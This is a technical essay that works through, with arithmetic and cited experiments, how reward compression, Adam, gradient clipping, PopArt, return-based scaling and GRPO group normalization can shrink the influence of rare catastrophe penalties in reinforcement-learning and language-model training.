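*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) uses a milder function based on the square root, with a small linear term. It turns −1,000 into about −41, and the compressed averages are 0.383 for the fast route and 0.350 for the slow one. The paper's agent also uses the Huber loss with a threshold of 1. This would reduce the catastrophe's influence further, and no penalty could then make the slow route score better.

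Pohlen and colleagues prove that compression does no harm in a deterministic task, where each action has only one possible outcome. There is nothing to average, and an increasing function keeps the values in the same order. Compression is also harmless if the function is linear, because it only rescales the rewards. Neither condition holds at the junction, where averaging compressed outcomes gives a different result from compressing their average. Their agent outperformed an average human on 40 of 42 Atari games, but these games are nearly deterministic, so the result provides little evidence about tasks with random outcomes.

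*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) measured the error in a task with random outcomes. Without a correction, the estimated values never came close to the true ones. The paper corrects the error by averaging partly on the original scale. The algorithm moves its uncompressed estimate a small fraction of the way towards the target, then compresses the result and updates the critic. It also learns positive and negative rewards separately.

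The solution works only if that fraction is small compared with the probability of the rare outcome. The paper's Atari agent used a fraction of 0.1. With the same settings at the junction, the method would estimate the expected penalty at about 0.0016 instead of 1. A fraction of 0.0001 would give an estimate of 0.95, but learning would be up to a thousand times slower.

Logarithmic compression also shrinks ordinary differences between large returns. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example in which a return rises from 19 to 20 but its logarithm rises by only 0.05. The paper recommends a function that is logarithmic for small returns and linear for larger ones. Such a function would also preserve most of a catastrophe penalty's size.

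DreamerV3 avoids the averaging problem by combining compression with classification. Its critic assigns probabilities to a set of possible returns, whose spacing grows exponentially with distance from zero. The algorithm then computes a value by averaging the uncompressed returns, weighted by these probabilities. If the critic learns the right probabilities, it values the fast route at −0.001. The size of the target does not affect the size of the gradient.

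The main risk is again a small error in probability. The lowest return on DreamerV3's scale is about −485 million, so wrongly giving it a probability of one in a billion would lower a prediction by about 0.49, unless an opposite error at the top of the scale cancelled it. Hafner and colleagues set the critic's output weights to zero at the start of training, so its first predictions are zero. When they removed this probability-based form of prediction from the agent, average performance on 14 varied tasks fell. Their results cover more than 150 tasks but do not report rare disasters separately.

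### Adam

Even if the critic's loss keeps the full penalty, the optimizer may not. Adam, the most widely used optimizer for neural networks, keeps two running averages for each weight. With the default settings that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, recommend, a new gradient g updates them as follows:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

The weight then moves by the learning rate times m/√v, ignoring a start-up correction and a tiny constant. Suppose a weight's gradient has been zero for a long time and a catastrophe then produces a large gradient g. Then m is 0.1g and √v is about 0.0316g, so the weight moves by 0.1/0.0316 ≈ 3.2 learning rates. The size of g cancels out, so a penalty of a million moves the weight no further than a penalty of a thousand.

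Because m fades gradually, the weight keeps moving after the catastrophe. If all later gradients are zero, it moves a total of about 32 times the learning rate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) proves in a simplified model that this movement stays bounded.

The spike also slows ordinary learning. If it is 1,000 times the weight's usual gradient, √v rises about 32-fold and later steps shrink by the same factor. The steps are still 19 times smaller than normal after 1,000 updates, and take about 5,800 updates to recover to half their normal size. Each weight has its own v, so the slowdown affects only weights that the catastrophe changed. In a shared network, however, these weights may also determine the values of safe states.

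Adam can make the agent underrate catastrophes if they are rare. It divides gradients by the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients. If catastrophes are frequent, v stays roughly constant, so Adam divides all gradients by about the same number and preserves their proportions. If they are rare, v is high just after a catastrophe, when the catastrophe's gradient is applied, and low when most ordinary gradients are applied, so Adam shrinks the catastrophe's gradient more.

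For a single weight with a small learning rate, Adam keeps about 1 − 1/(2k) of a very large penalty, where k is the average number of updates in every 1,000 that include a catastrophe. The formula assumes that catastrophes occur at random and applies when k is above one half. If the agent always goes fast and the algorithm draws batches of 32 trips, k is about 31 and 98 per cent of the penalty remains. With one trip per update, k is 1 and half of the penalty remains, which would put the fast route's value at about 0.5 instead of −0.001. Once fewer than one update in 2,000 includes a catastrophe, most of a very large penalty is lost. The cautious agent has one catastrophe in every 6,250 batches, well below that rate, so Adam weakens the penalty most for agents that have already learned to avoid the catastrophe.

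*Return-based Scaling* reports that, in 12 Atari games, Adam turned all losses above about 1 into updates of roughly the same size, while smaller losses led to smaller updates. With plain gradient descent, the agents played about as badly as random ones at every learning rate tested, so removing Adam is not a practical remedy for that kind of agent.

Kingma and Ba treat Adam's bounded step as an advantage because it makes a suitable learning rate easier to choose. It also keeps updates small when the gradient is noisy compared with its average, since the right direction is then uncertain. A rare catastrophe penalty creates this kind of noise even when the gradient from every catastrophe points in the right direction.

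### Gradient-norm clipping and PPO's ratio clip

Gradient-norm clipping limits the length of a batch's gradient. If the gradient exceeds this limit, the algorithm shrinks every component by the same factor. A catastrophe therefore keeps its weight relative to the other trips in its batch, but loses weight relative to trips in other batches.

Suppose a critic stores a single number for the fast route, so its gradient is the average error in the batch, and that gradient is limited to 1. About nine in ten batches of 100 fast trips contain no catastrophe and pull the prediction up towards 1. The rest would pull it down with a gradient of about 10, but the limit reduces that to 1. The prediction settles at 0.895, and the agent takes the fast route. With a limit above 1.9, the prediction would settle below 0.8.

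Larger batches reduce the problem because the algorithm averages more trips before it applies the limit. With batches of 1,000 fast trips and the same limit of 1, the prediction settles at about 0.14, which is low enough that the agent chooses to go slow.

Limits on gradient length differ widely between systems and even within one. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) lists DreamerV3's limits as 1,000 for the model of the environment and 100 for the actor and critic. These numbers do not translate directly into a maximum penalty, because a gradient's length also depends on the network and the loss. A designer can log how often the limit takes effect and whether it does so on batches that contain catastrophes.

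PPO's ratio clip can have a similar effect on the policy. Suppose every batch moves the probability of going fast to one of the clip's usual limits, 20 per cent up or down. Nine batches without a catastrophe and one with a catastrophe then multiply that probability by 1.2⁹ × 0.8, or about 4.

The rises and falls would balance only if about 45 per cent of batches contained a catastrophe, which would require about 600 fast trips per batch. With batches of 2,048 trips, the agent would settle at going fast on about 29 per cent of trips, whether C was 1,000 or a million.

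In the worst case, a catastrophe could take the probability far below the 20 per cent limit in one step, because the ratio clip does not limit the first update on a batch. Adam and gradient-norm clipping make such a step much less likely. Together, the three devices can make one batch's push against the fast route no stronger than another batch's push towards it. These figures come from arithmetic on the junction, and testing them would require an experiment that varies C and the batch size together.

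### Normalizing advantages within a batch

Many implementations of PPO also rescale the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single outlier among N otherwise equal values has a normalized size of √(N − 1), so one catastrophe among 2,048 trips has a normalized advantage of about −45, whatever C is. When C is 1,000, the standard deviation is about 22, so rescaling makes every ordinary advantage in that batch about 22 times smaller.

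Like gradient-norm clipping, normalization preserves the proportions within a batch. The distortion comes from batches without a catastrophe, where normalization enlarges ordinary differences. For an agent that tosses a coin at the junction, ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, so normalization multiplies the advantages in such a batch by ten.

The policy gradient for the coin-tossing agent shows how much this matters. A positive gradient makes the fast route more likely.

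| Batch of 2,048 trips | Share of batches | Gradient before normalization | Gradient after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 36% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| One catastrophe | 37% | −0.19 | −0.009 |
| Two catastrophes | 19% | −0.44 | −0.014 |
| Average over all batches | 100% | −0.20 | 0.17 |

Normalization reverses the direction of the average update, so the agent learns to go fast. A larger penalty does not help, because even an infinite one could not push the gradient for a single catastrophe below −0.011. Larger batches do help, because they are more likely to include a catastrophe, but the average update becomes negative only with more than about 8,000 trips per batch.

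The reversal is this strong because ordinary rewards at the junction hardly vary. If they were noisier, normalization would amplify them less in batches without a catastrophe. Normalizing smaller subsets of a batch separately makes the problem worse, and GRPO goes further by normalizing within each small group of answers.

Hafner and colleagues argue that dividing advantages by their standard deviation can amplify noise when rewards are sparse, and that a standard deviation close to zero can turn tiny rewards into large ones. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, instead divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, averaged over recent batches, and never divides by less than 1. They chose percentiles so that a few outliers would not shrink all the other returns.

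At the junction, the distance between those percentiles is at most 0.2, so DreamerV3 would divide by 1 and leave both the penalty and its noise at full size. The scaling also changes abruptly with the frequency of catastrophes. If they made up more than 5 per cent of the returns, as they might early in training, the 5th percentile would be −1,000, and the algorithm would divide every return by about 1,000.

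## Does PopArt preserve the severity of a catastrophe?

PopArt divides large targets by a running scale but multiplies the critic's output by the same scale, so the predictions stay in the original reward units. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted value can therefore still weigh a loss of 1,000 against a gain of 0.2. But training a policy on the normalized values can remove much of the penalty's effect.

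### The algorithm

The name is short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". When a new target Y arrives, the method of van Hasselt and colleagues first updates two running averages, one of the targets and one of their squares:

μ ← (1 − β) μ + β Y

ν ← (1 − β) ν + β Y²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

Here μ is the running mean, σ is the running standard deviation, and β sets how quickly both follow new data. The loss uses the normalized target, (Y − μ)/σ.

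The network's last layer has weights w and a bias b, and it turns the features h into a normalized output, w·h + b. The critic's actual prediction is σ(w·h + b) + μ. A change in σ and μ alone would alter this prediction for every state, so PopArt adjusts the last layer to compensate:

w_new = (σ/σ_new) w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

Substituting these into σ_new(w_new·h + b_new) + μ_new gives σ(w·h + b) + μ, so every prediction is unchanged. The algorithm takes a gradient step on the normalized error only after this adjustment.

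### A limit on normalized targets

No target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in absolute value after normalization, however extreme it is. To prove this, let d be the distance between the new target and the old mean. The new mean is μ + βd, so the target's distance from it is (1 − β)d. Expanding ν − μ² with the updated averages gives

σ_new² = (1 − β)σ² + β(1 − β)d²

The square of the normalized target is therefore

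(1 − β)²d² / σ_new² = (1 − β)d² / (σ² + βd²)

Since σ² cannot be negative, this is at most (1 − β)/β, and taking the square root gives the limit. PopArt updates σ with the new target before dividing the target by it, so a more extreme target is divided by a larger σ.

For β = 10⁻⁴, the value that van Hasselt and colleagues used in their Atari experiments, the limit is about 100. This limit holds only if the algorithm updates the statistics before the gradient step and processes one target at a time. If it averages a batch of 32 targets into each update, each target has a weight of β/32, and the limit rises to about 566.

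### One catastrophe

Suppose an agent at the junction has tossed a coin on each trip and has not yet had a catastrophe. Its targets are 0.8 and 1, so μ is 0.9 and σ is 0.1. With β = 10⁻⁴, a target of −1,000 then has these effects:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| σ | 0.1 | 10 |
| Normalized difference between 0.8 and 1 | 2 | 0.02 |

The catastrophe enters the loss at about −100. With the old statistics it would have entered at about −10,000.

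The adjustment to the last layer keeps the predictions from changing when σ rises. Before the catastrophe, the normalized outputs for the slow and fast routes are −1 and 1, which correspond to predictions of 0.8 and 1. If σ rose to 10 and the last layer stayed the same, the predictions would become about −9.2 and 10.8. The adjustment changes the normalized outputs to about 0 and 0.02, so the predictions stay at 0.8 and 1.

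If the penalty were 1,000,000 instead, σ would rise to about 10,000 and the normalized target for the catastrophe would again be about −100. The normalized difference between a slow trip and a safe fast one would shrink to 0.00002. Telling the two penalties apart therefore requires σ as well as the normalized target.

After the catastrophe, σ² is multiplied by 1 − β at each update, so σ takes about 14,000 updates to halve. The catastrophe's contribution to the variance takes about 92,000 updates to fall to that of the ordinary rewards. An agent that keeps tossing a coin has another catastrophe about every 2,000 trips, so with one target per update σ never returns to 0.1 and is typically about 22.

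A larger β gives a tighter limit and a faster recovery, but it also shrinks ordinary differences more at the moment of the catastrophe:

| β | Limit on a normalized target | σ after the catastrophe | Normalized difference of 0.2 | Updates for σ to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 459 | 0.0004 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 100 | 0.002 | 140 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 0.006 | 1,400 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10 | 0.02 | 14,000 |

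In the 2016 regression experiment, PopArt worked best with β at about 0.3, while a version that did not preserve outputs needed a β of 10⁻⁴. A β of 0.5 keeps all normalized targets between −1 and 1, but van Hasselt and colleagues show that it badly distorts the targets' distribution. They suggest using a smaller β and multiplying the normalized targets by a constant below 1.

A designer who expects a catastrophe can also start with a high σ. Van Hasselt and colleagues mention initial values of 10⁴ or 10⁶ for ν, which correspond to a σ of about 100 or 1,000. If σ starts at 1,000, the first catastrophe would enter the loss at about −1, but the difference between the two ordinary rewards would start at 0.0002.

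### Which layers learn from the catastrophe

PopArt mainly protects the lower layers. With plain gradient descent, updates to the last layer change predictions, in reward units, as much as they would without normalization, while updates to the lower layers are divided by σ². This follows from an equivalence that van Hasselt and colleagues prove.

In the two-weight critic, one catastrophe moved both weights from 1 to −9.01, which raised the fast route's prediction from 1 to about 81. If the critic used PopArt with the statistics from the coin-tossing example and a fixed bias, the top weight would still move to −9.01, but the lower weight would move only to 0.9. The prediction would fall to about −8.1, so the update would at least move it in the right direction.

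However, PopArt would not have protected the prediction for the safe side street, which fell by 50 after a catastrophe on the fast route. That critic was linear, so it had no lower layers for PopArt to protect. Output preservation keeps a change of scale from altering other predictions, but the gradient step that follows can still alter them.

The protection also limits how much the lower layers learn from a catastrophe. For a given top weight, their update is proportional to the error divided by σ². An ordinary error of 0.2 before the catastrophe gives 0.2/0.01 = 20, while the catastrophe gives only about 1,000/100 = 10, and a penalty of a million gives 0.01. A larger penalty therefore means a smaller first update to the layers that compute the features that could distinguish a dangerous state from a safe one. Later updates partly make up for this, because the top weight has grown in proportion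 to the penalty.

### Choosing the action with the highest value

PopArt preserves the full severity of the catastrophe in this example, unlike reward clipping or error clipping. It uses the same σ and μ for every action's prediction, and σ is positive, so rescaling never changes which action has the highest value. A critic that stores a separate value for each route and learns by plain gradient descent still settles at −0.001 for the fast route and 0.8 for the slow one.

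Small differences are harder to preserve. To choose correctly between the side street, worth 0.9, and the slow road, worth 0.8, the network must represent a difference of 0.1, which is a normalized difference of 0.01 when σ is 10. An error of 0.05 in the normalized output, which would have been harmless when σ was 0.1, changes the prediction by 0.5 and can reverse the choice.

Adam adds to the problem because its step size depends little on the size of the gradient. A step that changes a prediction by 0.001 when σ is 0.1 changes it by 0.1 when σ is 10. Larger steps help the critic reach a value near −1,000, but they make ordinary predictions less steady.

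In *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Thangarajah (2021) tested PopArt on a task with a similar range of rewards. In their game *Ponglantis*, the agent plays *Pong* for rewards of 1 and −1 until it scores 10 points, then moves to *Atlantis*, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. Averaged over five runs, the PopArt agent made no meaningful progress beyond the *Pong* phase.

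PopArt still did poorly when Dann and Thangarajah divided the *Atlantis* rewards by 10, so that rewards grew about a hundredfold between the phases. It learned reliably only when they divided the rewards by 100, which left a tenfold increase. They think PopArt probably struggled because reaching *Atlantis* raises σ, which weakens the learning signal from *Pong*. In another game, where rewards doubled with each point scored, the PopArt agent's prediction errors began to spike once it reached middling scores.

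When they also reversed *Ponglantis* so that *Atlantis* came first, the PopArt agent improved steadily. They conclude that the main difficulty is having to do well for small rewards before reaching large ones. But *Atlantis* provides nearly all of the score in the reversed version, so a rising score does not show that the agent also learned to play *Pong*.

A catastrophe penalty can create the same difficulty if an agent has to make many good low-stakes decisions before it reaches a dangerous one. But the large rewards in *Ponglantis* are positive and common in the second phase, so the test does not show how much a single rare penalty would harm low-stakes decisions.

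### Training a policy on normalized advantages

In an actor-critic agent, PopArt can also normalize the advantages that train the policy. Dividing every advantage by the same σ has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so on its own it would not change which route the policy learns to take. But an entropy bonus does not shrink with the advantages, so it gains weight relative to them.

With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the best policy's odds of going slow rather than fast are e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference in expected return between the routes. At C = 1,000 and τ = 0.1, the agent goes fast on about 0.03 per cent of trips. If PopArt divides the gap by σ, the odds become e^(gap/(στ)). If σ also matches the actual spread of the returns, an agent that starts by choosing each route with equal probability settles at going fast on about 40 per cent of trips. At that point, σ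 is 20 and the normalized gap is only 0.04.

Raising C does not solve this, because σ grows with the gap. Even as C grows without limit, the agent goes fast on about 37 per cent of trips. An agent that already goes fast on fewer than about 0.15 per cent of trips would stay cautious, because its σ is small and its normalized gap is large.

With a smaller bonus, τ = 0.01, the agent almost always goes slow at the junction. But if the risk were 1 in 100,000 and C were 100,000, an agent with the same bonus would again go fast on about 40 per cent of trips.

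The order of the updates also matters. If the algorithm updates the statistics first, with β = 10⁻⁴, a catastrophe contributes at most 100 normalized units. At one catastrophe per 1,000 fast trips, that averages at most 0.1 per fast trip. The reward for a safe fast trip is 0.2 higher than for a slow one, which exceeds 0.1 normalized units whenever σ is below 2.

After a catastrophe with C = 1,000, σ falls from 10 to 2 in about 32,000 updates. The cautious agent, which takes the fast route on one trip in 200, has a catastrophe once every 200,000 trips. With one target per update, σ is therefore usually below 2. The average update then favours the fast route, until fast trips become common enough to keep σ high.

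Updating the statistics after the gradient step avoids this distortion, because the catastrophe and the trips just before it are divided by nearly the same σ. But the limit no longer applies to the catastrophe, which enters the policy update at about −10,000 in the coin-tossing example and can disrupt training. The designer has to choose between risking this disruption and understating the penalty.

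### Several tasks at once

PopArt has been most successful in agents that learn many tasks together. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single agent on 57 Atari games. Each game had its own μ, σ and value output, but all games shared one policy. The algorithm normalized the critic's targets and the policy's advantages so that every game had a similar influence on learning.

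The table shows the agent's median score across the games, where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is human performance. The researchers added PopArt to IMPALA, a distributed actor-critic agent.

| Training rewards | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original | 0.3% | 107.0% |

A version with a separate value output for each game but no normalization did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the extra outputs do not explain the improvement. The normalization statistics differed greatly between games, with μ exceeding 2,500 in *Crazy Climber* but never rising above 15 in *Bowling*.

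Equal influence is useful when the size of a game's scores is arbitrary, but it removes severity that a designer has expressed through the size of the rewards. Suppose the agent that tosses a coin at the junction also learns a parking task, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Before normalization, the gap between the better and worse actions is 0.8 at the junction and 1 in the parking task. Dividing by the standard deviations, which are about 22 and 0.5, changes these gaps to 0.036 and 2. If the two tasks compete for the same network weights, the parking gap then counts about 56 times as much as the junction gap.

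Hessel and colleagues kept σ between 0.0001 and 1,000,000 to prevent numerical problems. The lower limit matters when a task's rewards are extremely sparse. With their β of 0.0003 and one target per update, a single catastrophe would need a penalty of about 58 million to bring σ to the upper limit.

In their implementation, the gradient step comes before the update to the statistics, so the theoretical limit does not cover the first catastrophe. They note that a designer could reverse the order, but they did not need to. They also averaged the targets in each short run of experience before updating the statistics. If a run contained 19 ordinary trips and one catastrophe, the update would use a target of about −49 instead of −1,000, and σ would rise much less. Their agents also clipped the gradient's length, which would reduce the first catastrophe's effect.

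### Return-based scaling

*Return-based Scaling* proposes a simpler method that divides the critic's errors, and leaves its targets and last layer alone. The divisor is

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × E(G²)

where R is the reward and G is the return. The discount factor γ counts as variable because it drops to zero at the end of an episode. In a long episode with γ close to 1, Var(γ) is roughly one divided by the number of steps, so the second term reflects how large the returns are relative to the episode's length. The statistics cover all the data the agent has ever seen, so the method has no β to tune.

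At the junction, every trip ends after one step, so σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, as in the reward-scaling wrappers. If σ jumps to about 22 at the coin-tossing agent's first catastrophe, dividing by it turns an error of −1,001 into about −45. Because σ is computed from all past data, it changes little between updates late in training. Dividing every error by a nearly constant number leaves the critic's final values almost unchanged, so the penalty keeps its severity.

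The algorithm's safeguard against the first very large reward can weaken the penalty. It also calculates σ for the current batch and divides by whichever σ is larger. Suppose the agent always goes fast and trains on batches of 32 trips. The overall σ is 31.6, but a batch with one catastrophe has a σ of about 174, so the algorithm shrinks its errors more than five times as much as those in a batch without one. The fast route's estimated value settles at about 0.815 instead of −0.001, and the agent keeps going fast. C would have to exceed about 1,080, instead of 199, to make the slow route look better.

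This distortion shrinks as batches grow. The experiments in *Return-based Scaling* used batches of 32 sequences of 80 steps each, so one catastrophe would have raised a batch's σ far less.

The Atari game *Asterix* provided an accidental test of a catastrophe penalty. Its six-digit score counter resets at 1,000,000, giving the agent a reward of −1,000,000, so the best policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. The size of the loss and learning both stayed stable with return-based scaling, but with PopArt the loss jumped and performance collapsed repeatedly. The paper attributes this to PopArt's faster changes of scale.

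The PopArt agent's settings may also have contributed. It used a β of 0.001, which should limit normalized targets to about 32, but its σ could not exceed 1,000. A target of −1,000,000 would need a σ of about 31,600 to stay within that limit. With the cap, its normalized value in the loss is about −1,000. The comparison also used only one run per game.

In *Asterix*, the agent learned ten sets of values at once, half of them from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, which reduced the penalty for the reset to 1. Before each episode, the system chose which set would control the agent, based on the scores each had achieved. Stable learning in this game therefore does not show that the agent took the full penalty into account.

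Across 57 games, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to an agent with one set of values, probably because Adam already compensated for most differences in scale. It greatly improved an agent with ten sets of values, which shared a network despite having very different scales.

### Percentile scaling

The scale can also be set from percentiles, so that a chosen share of the targets falls between −1 and 1 after normalization. In a version that van Hasselt and colleagues describe, μ is halfway between an upper and a lower percentile, and σ is half the distance between them. If the range includes every target, the largest error is small, but a single outlier can make all other updates tiny. They therefore expect that leaving some extreme targets outside the range usually works better.

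A rare catastrophe affects the scale only if its probability exceeds the share of targets left out at the lower end of the range used to set the scale. Suppose the range covers 99 per cent of targets, leaving out 0.5 per cent at each end. Catastrophes make up 0.05 per cent of the coin-tossing agent's trips, so they do not affect the scale. With μ still at 0.9 and σ at 0.1, the ordinary rewards remain 2 apart after normalisation, but the catastrophe enters the loss at about −10,000.

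If the range covered 99.95 per cent of targets, it would include the catastrophes. σ would rise to about 500, the catastrophe would be normalised to −1, and the normalised difference between the ordinary rewards would fall to 0.0004. A small change in the chosen percentile or in the agent's behaviour can therefore switch the problem from very large updates to ordinary differences that are almost undetectable.

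DreamerV3's percentile range normally excludes catastrophes at the junction, and it changes gradually. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* lists a decay of 0.99 per batch, so a single batch with more than 5 per cent catastrophes would raise the range from 0.2 to about 10. The range would then take about 250 ordinary batches to fall below 1, the algorithm's smallest divisor. Until then, the fixed entropy bonus would have more weight relative to every return.

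### Tests at three reward scales

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, compared A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, with and without PopArt when every reward was multiplied by the same factor. The agents played Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Luo trained 12 agents in each condition for about 116,000 steps. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

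| All rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt restored learning when the rewards were a thousand times larger, slightly reduced performance at the original scale, and did not help when the rewards were a thousand times smaller. Luo checked whether the minimum allowed value of σ had caused the failure at the small scale and found that σ stayed above it throughout. The entropy bonus, which had a weight of 0.01, is another possible cause. If the policy learned from advantages in the original units, rewards of about 0.001 would be too small to outweigh the bonus.

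The success at the large scale is weak evidence of how PopArt handles a catastrophe penalty. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 also multiplies μ and σ by 1,000 once they have adjusted, so the normalized targets are the same as before. At the junction, the rewards would become 800 for the slow route, 1,000 for a safe fast trip and −1,000,000 for a catastrophe, and PopArt would normalize them to the same values as the original rewards. Introducing a penalty of 1,000 for one fast trip in a thousand raises σ but leaves the ordinary rewards at 0.8 and 1, so the normalized difference between them shrinks. A more direct test would keep the ordinary rewards in Catch fixed, add a rare penalty and vary its size.

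## What does group normalization do to severe penalties in language-model training?

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models, computes a new scale for each prompt from a handful of answers, whereas PopArt computes its scale from a long history of targets. Because the GRPO group is so small, one catastrophe sets the scale for all the other answers in it.

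GRPO needs no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often between four and sixteen, and a program or another model gives each answer a reward. The advantage of answer i is its distance from the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

### One catastrophe among eight answers

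Suppose seven of eight answers earn the same reward and the eighth causes a catastrophe, which makes its reward lower by X. The seven are then X/8 above the mean and the catastrophe is 7X/8 below it. The variance is

(7 × (X/8)² + (7X/8)²) / 8 = 7X²/64

so the standard deviation is √7 X/8, and the advantages are

catastrophe: −(7X/8) / (√7 X/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

each other answer: (X/8) / (√7 X/8) = 1/√7 ≈ 0.38

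In a group of eight answers where the other seven have equal rewards, a catastrophe scores −2.65 whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000, because normalization cancels the penalty's size. A missing bracket penalized by 0.01 would also score −2.65. In a group of G answers, the penalized answer scores −√(G−1) and each of the others scores 1/√(G−1). Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which gives −2.47 and 0.35 for a group of eight. With only two answers, the better one scores 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that normalization in this case keeps only the sign of the difference.

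A large penalty also flattens the differences among the acceptable answers. Let the junction be a prompt and each answer a trip, and take a group with four slow trips, three safe fast trips and one more fast trip:

| The eighth trip | Its advantage | Difference in advantage between a safe fast trip and a slow one |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 2 |
| Catastrophe, C = 1 | −2.62 | 0.32 |
| Catastrophe, C = 10 | −2.64 | 0.056 |
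| Catastrophe, C = 1,000 | −2.65 | 0.0006 |
| Catastrophe, C = 10,000 | −2.65 | 0.00006 |

Raising the penalty C from 1 to 10,000 adds almost no pressure against the catastrophe but removes nearly all the information about how the other seven trips differ. Suppose six answers solve a task and earn 1, one fails and earns 0, and one incurs a penalty of 1,000. The failed answer then has an advantage of 0.375 and each correct answer has 0.378, so the update reinforces the failure almost as strongly as each success.

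Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove these limits for groups of any size. They also measured the flattening, without retraining the model, on saved rewards for a 4-billion-parameter model's answers in groups of 16. When they shifted one reward in each group by a large amount, the differences in advantage among the other answers shrank to 3.5 per cent of their original size.

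Li and colleagues prove that replacing the mean with a robust centre, which one outlier hardly moves, is not enough as long as all the answers share one divisor. If the divisor stays moderate, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. If the divisor grows with the outlier, the differences among the other answers vanish. Their method limits each reward's distance from the centre before dividing, which kept 52 per cent of those differences in the same test. Because it treats the outlier as a scoring error, it protects the acceptable answers but does not restore the severity of the penalty for a genuine catastrophe.

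### The average update at the junction

A negative advantage of any size will discourage an answer that always causes a catastrophe, such as an agent's command that wipes a disk. An answer with a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe is harder to discourage, because most groups contain no catastrophe.

Suppose the model tosses a coin at the junction and takes eight trips per group. Only 0.4 per cent of groups contain a catastrophe. In the others, the sole difference between trips is the 0.2 that a fast trip gains, and division by the standard deviation enlarges it to full size. Using the one-parameter policy, where a positive gradient makes the fast route more likely:

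| Group of eight trips | Average gradient, mean subtracted only | Average gradient, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| One catastrophe | −55 | −0.17 |
| Average over all groups | −0.18 | 0.46 |

With the division, the model learns to go fast whatever the value of C. The average update would make the fast route less likely only if about 26 per cent of fast trips ended in a catastrophe, but at C = 1,000 the slow route is the better choice once the risk exceeds about 1 in 5,000. Normalizing advantages over a whole batch has the same effect in PPO, but a batch of thousands of trips is far more likely to contain a catastrophe than a group of eight.

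Subtracting the mean does not cause this harm. Because the mean includes each answer's own reward, the subtraction shrinks the average update to 7/8 of its size but doesn't change its direction. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps the subtraction but drops the division, so the noise returns at full size, as the −55 in the table shows.

### A penalty for overconfidence

None of the language-model experiments below used a severe penalty. They show the mechanism with small or moderate rewards, and its effect at C = 1,000 is an inference from the arithmetic.

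In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, the closest parallel to the junction, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, an overconfident model usually earns slightly more but occasionally loses much more.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9, and a group contains two answers, one predicting 0.9 and the other 0.99, both rewarded on the same outcome. The 0.99 answer earns 0.095 more than the other if the event happens and 2.3 less if it does not, so on average it earns 0.14 less. After normalization, however, it receives 1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.8.

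In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation with 20 kinds of question, GRPO pushed the predictions to the lowest or highest probability available. The calibration error (the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies) was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO skipped the division by the standard deviation. They then trained the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO, which uses a learned critic, also gave well-calibrated predictions in both tests.

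Accuracy was nearly the same for all the methods, at 67 or 68 per cent on the gene task, so a designer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Someone who plotted only clipped rewards would likewise miss the catastrophes of an agent that always goes fast. The largest possible penalty in these experiments was about 4.6, for assigning a 1 per cent probability to something that happened.

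### Small rewards that take over the update

Group normalization can ruin training by enlarging trivial differences in reward, even when no reward is large. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks with a reward of 10 for success and a bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. The bonus could change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

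Early in training, all the attempts in a group often failed, so their rewards differed only because of the bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions. The division scaled those differences up to the size of a real success. The agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Wang tried bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate fell to 1 per cent or less with all three, because the weight cancels in such groups just as C does. Removing only the division brought the success rate back to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

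Wang's system combined every step of four attempts into one group of up to 200 values, so a single outlier could have an advantage of about −14 instead of −2.65. A larger group allows a catastrophe to have a more negative advantage, but the limit still does not depend on the penalty size C.

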